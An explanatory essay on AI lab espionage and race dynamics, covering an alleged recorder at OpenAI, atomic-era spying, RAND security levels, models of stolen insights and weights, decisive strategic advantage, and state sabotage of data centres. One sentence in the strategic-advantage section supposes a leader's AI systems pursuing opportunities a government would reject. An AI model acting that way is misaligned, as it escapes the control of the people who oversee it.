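In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of trying to intercept conversations. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reported that OpenAI had found a hidden recorder in an executive conference room and had evidence of plans to place more. The company said the device had been there for only a few days. OpenAI reported the device to the FBI and fired the engineer.

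The complaint does not explain what the engineer intended to do with any recordings, and no court has yet decided whether the accusation is true. OpenAI said it had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. That is reassuring about the weights but less so about insights, because a recording of executives discussing a new method might reveal it without any access to files. If the accusation is true, someone inside a lab sought the kind of spoken information that RAND's experts were worried about.

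RAND's five levels are based partly on how many skilled people an attacker has and how long they spend on the attack. If AI agents can do much of those people's work, a small group may soon be able to mount an attack that used to take a large one. Labs can use the same agents to look for weaknesses before attackers do. OpenAI says its own models helped it trace the hidden recorder.

Some accusations are between American companies and don't involve a foreign government. *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* (Forlini, 2026) describes Apple's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. These claims are also unproven.

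### Thefts that stay secret

The known cases are those that somebody detected and made public. A company may never notice that an employee has described a method to a competitor, and one that does notice may keep quiet. In 2024, The New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from staff discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company built its models. OpenAI had told its employees and board about the breach, but not the public.

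A successful theft can also look like independent discovery or the work of someone who changed jobs. *Situational Awareness* predicted in 2024 that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. Chinese labs have stayed several months behind since then. We might see that gap if the prediction was right, but also if the Chinese labs relied on published research and their own work. The lack of a known case is therefore only weak evidence that theft is rare.

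Soviet spying on the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War shows how long a theft can stay secret. The project's laboratory at Los Alamos had guards, censored mail, travel restrictions and staff who lived on site, much like RAND's level 5. At least four people there still passed information to the Soviet Union. The physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed in 1950. The public did not learn about another physicist, Theodore Hall, until the mid-1990s, although the FBI had questioned him in 1951. Historians identified a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, in 2019, more than 70 years after he worked at the laboratory.

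### How much did past espionage achieve?

Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the Americans first tested one. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without information from spies. On that estimate, espionage saved them roughly two or three years. The Soviet Union still had to find enough uranium and build the plants to process it.

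The bomb is an unusually favourable case for a thief, because the stolen design was for a single object that the Americans had already shown would work. East Germany's experience better shows what happens when a state steals many ordinary industrial secrets.

In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), the economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson compared records of the information that East German informants supplied between 1970 and 1989 with the productivity gap between West and East German industries. Productivity here means how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. East German industries that received more stolen information tended to catch up more. The economists estimated that without espionage, the average gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger.

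Despite this benefit, East Germany remained far behind West Germany after two decades of systematic spying. A small number of high-quality items accounted for most of the gains, and industries already close to the West German level benefited most. Both findings suggest that theft by a rival lab near the frontier would be more worrying than theft by a distant one. However, the study covers factories in a planned economy, and a software technique may spread through an AI lab much faster than a manufacturing method spreads through an industry. The resources and skills a rival needs to use a stolen insight may therefore matter as much as its ability to steal one.

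Secrecy has sometimes worked. *Situational Awareness* describes how Enrico Fermi's measurements in 1940 suggested that graphite could be used in a nuclear reactor, and how his colleagues persuaded him to keep such results secret. German physicists got a misleading result from impure graphite and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed the German project, but the episode shows that even a single measurement can be worth protecting.

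### Why strong security would slow research

Research depends on people comparing results and combining ideas from different projects, which compartments are meant to limit. A researcher working on a new optimiser might not know that a colleague in another compartment has already found out why it fails on large models. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the level 5 ban on working in several top compartments particularly difficult for AI research.

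Los Alamos faced the same problem. General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project, wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required, but the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, let them discuss the bomb as a whole at regular meetings. These discussions probably helped them solve problems faster, but also meant that a spy among them could learn about far more than his own job.

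The higher levels would restrict staff's personal lives as well as their work. At level 4, staff would face strict rules about foreign travel, have to report some personal relationships, and need approval to publish. At level 5, they could not work from home. Some researchers would presumably leave for a lab with fewer restrictions and take their knowledge with them. Level 4 also excludes AI coding assistants that run outside the lab's own systems, although a leading developer could use its own models instead.

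RAND's experts mostly accepted that strict security was necessary against strong attackers and would be very costly, but they disagreed about whether it was worth it. The answer depends on how much security slows research and how much it lowers the chance of theft. Suppose strict security slows a lab by 10 percent, a little over a month of progress each year, and a theft would wipe out a six-month lead. On average, the security preserves more of the lead than it loses if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points. If it slowed research by half, the lab would lose six months every year, as much as from a theft.

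*Situational Awareness* argues that a country has more reason than a single company to accept a 10 percent slowdown in exchange for better security. A lab that accepts it alone may fall behind a domestic competitor, so each lab has a reason to wait for the others. If all the country's labs accept it, the country loses little compared with having every secret stolen. This is a good argument for common rules if the slowdown really is near 10 percent, but nobody has measured how much the higher security levels would slow an AI lab.

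Automating research could make secrecy easier or harder to maintain. AI systems don't travel, socialize or move to a competitor, and a lab that relied on them for research could let fewer people see its methods. But limiting each system's access to the others' work would still stop them from building on each other's results, and anyone who gained control of a system with access to all the work could learn everything at once.

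Labs would have to decide how much security to put in place long before they knew whether an explosion was coming. Secure buildings, trusted suppliers and staff vetting can take years to arrange, and some of these measures may require government help. A lab that waited until its AI could do most of the research might still be building its secure site when the most valuable insights appeared.

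## Would a copied insight let the rival catch up?

A rival with about as many chips as the leader could probably stay close by copying its insights, as long as it put each one to use quickly. A rival with a tenth of the chips would get much better AI from the same insights but would still fall behind. A delay sets a rival back further when the leader is moving faster, and once AI does the research, the leader can make years of progress in a few months.

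### What it takes to use an insight

Suppose a spy steals a page describing a better way to train models on long research tasks. The rival's engineers must first implement the method in their own training code, which may run on different chips. They also need suitable practice tasks and graders, small test runs to find the right settings, and enough compute for a full training run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore argue that a stolen method is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to use it.

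The page will also leave things out. For example, training might tend to collapse in the third week unless someone lowers a certain setting, and nobody wrote this down because everyone at the leading lab knows it. The rival would have to make the same mistake and find the same fix, or hire somebody who already knew the fix.

DeepSeek already had the hardware to follow a leading lab before its R1 model made doing so look cheap. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* says DeepSeek succeeded because it bought a large number of chips just before American restrictions took effect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

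Some insights, such as techniques for improving a model after its initial training or while it runs, are fairly cheap to apply, so a small team could use them on a model that anyone can download. A group that couldn't use a secret insight itself could sell it to one that could.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of an insight with lasting value. The technique trains a model to give answers that people prefer, and a rival that stole it before publication could have improved every language model it trained afterward.

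### The same secret in three labs

In this example, a leader with 100 units of compute finds an insight that raises efficiency tenfold. Three rivals, whose algorithms had been as good as the leader's, all steal it. The last column of the table uses the growth equation with λ = 0.6 and assumes that AI does all the research.

| Rival's compute | Gap in effective compute before the theft | Gap after the theft | Research speed compared with the leader's |
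|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 10-fold | None | The same |
| 10 units | 100-fold | 10-fold | About a quarter |
| 1 unit | 1,000-fold | 100-fold | About a sixteenth |

Stealing the leader's algorithms would still leave the rival with fewer chips. *Situational Awareness* estimates that stealing American labs' secrets would help China at least as much as a cluster ten times larger. That may be right compared with not having the secrets. But the leader still has them too, and they make its own cluster ten times as useful, so stealing them wouldn't make up for having a tenth as many chips.

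The rival with 10 units does end up with 100 units of effective compute, as much as the leader had before its discovery. It could then build the kind of model the leader had been building. This matters to a government that is worried more about a particular ability, such as helping to design a biological weapon, than about who is ahead.

The table may overstate how well the smaller rivals would do. An insight like the transformer brings larger gains in larger training runs, so a lab that can afford only small runs would get less than the full tenfold improvement.

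More or better researchers could make up for some of the missing chips. In the AI Futures Project's model, a thousand times as much research talent, with every researcher as good as today's best, makes progress only 25 times as fast. The group concludes that it would barely matter if China had two to four times as much talent as the United States. That seems too strong. If speed rises with a fixed power of talent, the same numbers imply that progress would be 1.4 times as fast with twice the talent and 1.9 times as fast with four times the talent. The true figures are probably lower, because part of the 25-fold gain comes from the researchers' quality. The advantage would also shrink once AI did the research, because the number of researchers would then depend on chips.

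### Who has enough chips?

Other American labs are the rivals best placed to use a copied insight. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five of them were using at the end of 2025, in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Lab | Millions of H100 equivalents | Compared with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 100% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 91% |
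| Anthropic | 1.19 | 68% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 57% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 35% |

The ranges are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI. These totals also include chips that serve customers, which took up about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. A lab with half of OpenAI's total could therefore match its research compute by serving no customers, though it would lose the revenue that pays for new chips.

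Chinese labs have much less compute. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, only slightly more than OpenAI alone was using, and many companies have to share it.

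Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a lower figure of just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, because it leaves out smuggled chips. It also leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The gap will probably widen unless the rules change. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that Chinese models could lag by as much as nine months. Chip exports to China could reverse some of this. In April, Nvidia was preparing to sell China its H200, a better chip than those it had been allowed to sell there.

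A Chinese lab can still gather enough chips to train a model that matches a leading one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) notes that export controls are less effective at limiting a single training run than a whole country's AI industry. But labs with equally good models don't have equal research labour if one has more chips, because it can run more copies of its model.

### What a six-month lead is worth

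Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that algorithmic efficiency has been growing about threefold a year. If a rival is *t* years behind and the leader's research runs *s* times as fast as it does today, then

gap in efficiency = 3^(*s* × *t*)

| Rival's lag | Research at today's speed | 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 2.3-fold | 16-fold |
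| 6 months | 1.7-fold | 5.2-fold | 243-fold |
| 9 months | 2.3-fold | 12-fold | About 3,800-fold |

At today's pace of research, a lab six months behind could make up the difference with 1.7 times as many chips. If research ran ten times as fast, a six-month lag would equal five years of progress at today's pace, and the lab would need 243 times as many chips.

The gap can also shrink by itself. If the leader's self-improvement loop weakens and its research slows from ten times today's speed to twice today's speed, a three-month lag shrinks from a 16-fold gap to a 1.7-fold one. A rival that kept competing through a short burst might then be close behind again, unless the leader had used the burst to do something irreversible.

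### One theft or continuous access

At ten times today's speed, the leader's algorithms become three times as efficient every 1.2 months. Suppose a rival has a permanent source inside the lab and learns of each improvement immediately, but needs three months to put it to use. The rival will always be two and a half improvements behind, so its algorithms will be about one sixteenth as efficient as the leader's.

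A 16-fold gap, or four doublings, would be worth about 18 points on Epoch AI's index, based on the relationship that Cunningham and colleagues found between training compute and test scores. That is slightly more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Even with all the leader's secrets, the rival would still be using AI that looked a generation or more out of date.

The result depends on the rival working on several improvements at once. If it had to finish applying one before starting the next, it would adopt four a year while the leader found ten, and after a year the gap would be more than 700-fold. But AI agents might cut the time needed to apply an insight from three months to half a month. That would shrink the gap to 1.6-fold, which better access to chips could easily make up for.

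A single theft works differently, because the rival must make all later progress itself. The table compares the two cases one year after a theft that reveals all of the leader's methods. It assumes that the leader keeps making progress at ten times today's speed and that the rival needs three months to apply what it stole.

| What the rival has | Gap in algorithmic efficiency after a year |
|---|---|
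| Continuous access to new insights | 16-fold |
| One theft, its own automated research and as many chips as the leader | 16-fold |
| One theft, its own automated research and a tenth of the chips | About 7,500-fold |
| One theft, and research that stays at today's speed | About 26,000-fold |

If a rival has plenty of chips, one theft that lets it start its own self-improvement loop is as useful as a permanent spy, so it might need to hire only one person at the right moment. A rival with few chips depends much more on continuous access. A large country with a tenth of the leader's compute would therefore have a strong reason to keep a source in place for years.

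A rival with continuous access and as many chips as the leader could even pull ahead, because it would combine the leader's discoveries with its own, which the leader couldn't see. The benefit would be small if both labs were making mostly the same discoveries.

### Stealing the researcher

The weights of a model that can do AI research may be the most valuable thing to steal near the start of an explosion. *Situational Awareness* argues that China could use such a model to automate its own research immediately, even if it had been far behind, and that any American lead would vanish.

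Unlike a stolen document, the stolen model could find new insights, and the rival wouldn't need many chips to notice a difference. Chan and colleagues estimate that even a tenth of OpenAI's chips could run at least 200,000 AI researchers, far more than the number of people any AI lab employs.

But the American lead would disappear only briefly. At λ = 0.6, a rival with a tenth of the chips would make progress about a quarter as fast as the leader, so the lead would start growing again from the day of the theft. The claim is more plausible if the leader has paused to make its systems safe, or if the two sides have similar numbers of chips.

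A theft could make the race more dangerous even if it doesn't change who is ahead. In *Situational Awareness*, a lead of one to two years gives the leader a reasonable margin for safety work, while a lead of one to two months gives it almost none. A leader that learns of a theft may cut tests short, and the rival may skip them altogether.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain focuses on AI that speeds up AI research. In early 2027, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's model Agent-2, and by the middle of that year AI has made the company's research ten times as fast.

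In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China gets closer but never catches up. It stays three to six months behind through 2028 because it is short of chips. China combines two thirds of its compute in one national project, which then has 10 percent of the world's total, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent. By the growth equation, the Chinese project would progress about two thirds to four fifths as fast as the American company and fall roughly another three or four months behind each year.

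AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, describes a similar theft. The leading Chinese company is more than six months behind when it receives Agent-2's stolen weights. It adapts the model and prepares to release it under its own name, so in this case the theft replaces the slow work of training a comparable model.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) explains why *AI 2027* has only one theft of weights but a much longer leak of secrets. After Agent-2 is stolen, OpenBrain makes its weights much harder to steal, with government help. Its secrets can still leak, because a spy would need to pass on only about a kilobyte of text a month to reveal a tenth of the most important new information. Dean expects around 2,000 employees to have access to such secrets in 2026, and up to 1 percent of them, or about 20 people, to be spies or under pressure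 from a foreign government.

In the forecast, OpenBrain cuts that access to 200 people during 2027. If each had a 1 percent chance of working for the other side, the chance of at least one spy would still be 87 percent. Dean estimates that the last spy would lose access that August, when the company narrows the group to about 100. These figures are informed guesses, partly based on polls at security workshops, but they make it plausible that a rival would have continuous access early in an explosion and lose it as automation let the leader manage with fewer people.

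Some of the scenario's assumptions now look too favourable to China. The scenario gave China 15 percent of the world's advanced chips, but Epoch AI's more recent estimate is about 10 percent. Dean also expected China to start merging its companies' efforts around the middle of 2026, but in October Epoch AI was still writing about six separate leading firms. Together they earned about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. If an explosion began under these conditions, a Chinese lab that stole the same model would probably fall behind faster than in the scenario.

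### Could a temporary lead become permanent?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to let one project take complete control of the world. Whether any project gets one depends largely on how long the change from human-level AI to superintelligence takes, compared with how far the leading project is ahead of the next. If the change takes a few days and the leading project is months ahead, it will probably finish before the next one begins. If the change takes ten years, several projects will be going through it at the same time.

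Bostrom thought a transition lasting months could produce either one superintelligence or more than one. Current estimates are roughly in this range. Rivals are estimated to be about four to seven months behind, and many forecasters expect an explosion, if one comes, to take about a year. Copying matters most in this range, because shortening a rival's lag by three months could determine whether there is one superintelligence or two.

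Whitfill and Wu quote Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as writing in 2025 that because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Anthropic made a related argument in May 2026, in two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies have a commanding lead because they have tightened controls on chips and distillation, while in the other they have not, and China is close behind. Anthropic may be right about chips, but its models compete with Chinese ones, so it has a commercial reason to favour such controls.

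A lead in algorithms can't last forever by itself, because software can only improve so far. Davidson and Houlden's median guess was that this limit is about 11 years of progress away at recent rates. At ten times that speed, the leader would reach it in about 13 months. A rival with equal chips and a three-month lag would reach it three months later, and one working a quarter as fast as the leader would take more than four years. To make its advantage permanent, the leader would have to use the time before rivals catch up to build far more chips and factories than anyone else, or to stop its rivals from continuing.

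In three months, it would be hard for the leader to build new factories, even with excellent plans, or to coerce a government with nuclear weapons, even with much better software. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and did not use them to prevent the Soviet Union from building its own. But an AI leader that stayed ahead for four years could turn better AI into better weapons, cyberattacks and defences, and its AI systems might pursue opportunities that a human government would miss or reject.

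Other writers doubt that building very advanced AI first would decide the contest. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, agreed in testimony to Congress in April 2026 that Chinese labs are short of compute and several months or more behind. But he argued that compute would be decisive only if the contest were purely a race to AGI, and that China is putting more emphasis on using AI widely and efficiently.

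History gives this view some support. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued that countries have gained most from major technologies by spreading them through the whole economy, and that the country that invents a technology isn't always the best at spreading it. A Chinese factory with a slightly older model might benefit more than an American one without AI. But Ding's examples played out over decades. If AI made several decades of progress in a few years, a country that was good at adopting technology might always be adopting something obsolete.

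### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

A rival that can't catch up could try to slow the leader down. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that if one state made a bid for AI dominance, others would sabotage its projects. They expect those states to start with spying and secret cyberattacks and, if those failed, to physically attack data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think that fear of sabotage could deter states from racing for superintelligence.

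Sabotage would let a rival close a large gap without additional chips. If the leader's research is running ten times as fast as today, it would lose ten months of progress at today's pace for each month it was interrupted. A rival that has continuous access to the leader's research but is always three months behind would catch up if it stopped the leader for three months while it finished applying what it had already stolen.

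The threat works only if a rival can tell in time that an explosion is coming. Satellites can detect a new data centre, but not an insight that makes an old one ten times as productive. The rival would need good spies inside the leading lab, and might still be unsure if the lab had reduced the number of people who knew its secrets. It might then act too late, or attack over a false alarm.

It is also unclear what would justify an attack. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable event, but here it would have to strike first, in response to research that is gradually becoming more automated. No obvious line separates a lab whose AI does 60 percent of the work from one whose AI does 80 percent. If states set the line too low, they will threaten each other over ordinary commercial research, and if they set it too high, the fastest part of the explosion may be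 over before anyone acts.

Even a successful attack might not achieve much. Destroying chips would cause a long delay, but the leader could keep copies of its weights and code elsewhere, and its staff would remember the insight. American data centres are spread out, so an attacker would have to hit many of them. Bombing targets inside a country with nuclear weapons could also start a war, which makes the threat less believable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states say in advance how they would respond to each step, and build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

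In Dean's forecast, China worries about American cyberattacks, so it disconnects its systems from outside networks and watches its researchers closely. Those measures would protect it from an attack but also make it even harder for anyone else to see how far its research had got.

The proposal is more convincing as a prediction that governments would interfere with a leader than as a way to keep the peace. It also explains little about competition between two labs in the same country. A company can't bomb its competitor's data centre, but it may have nearly as many chips, and it can offer a job to the researcher who knows the secret.
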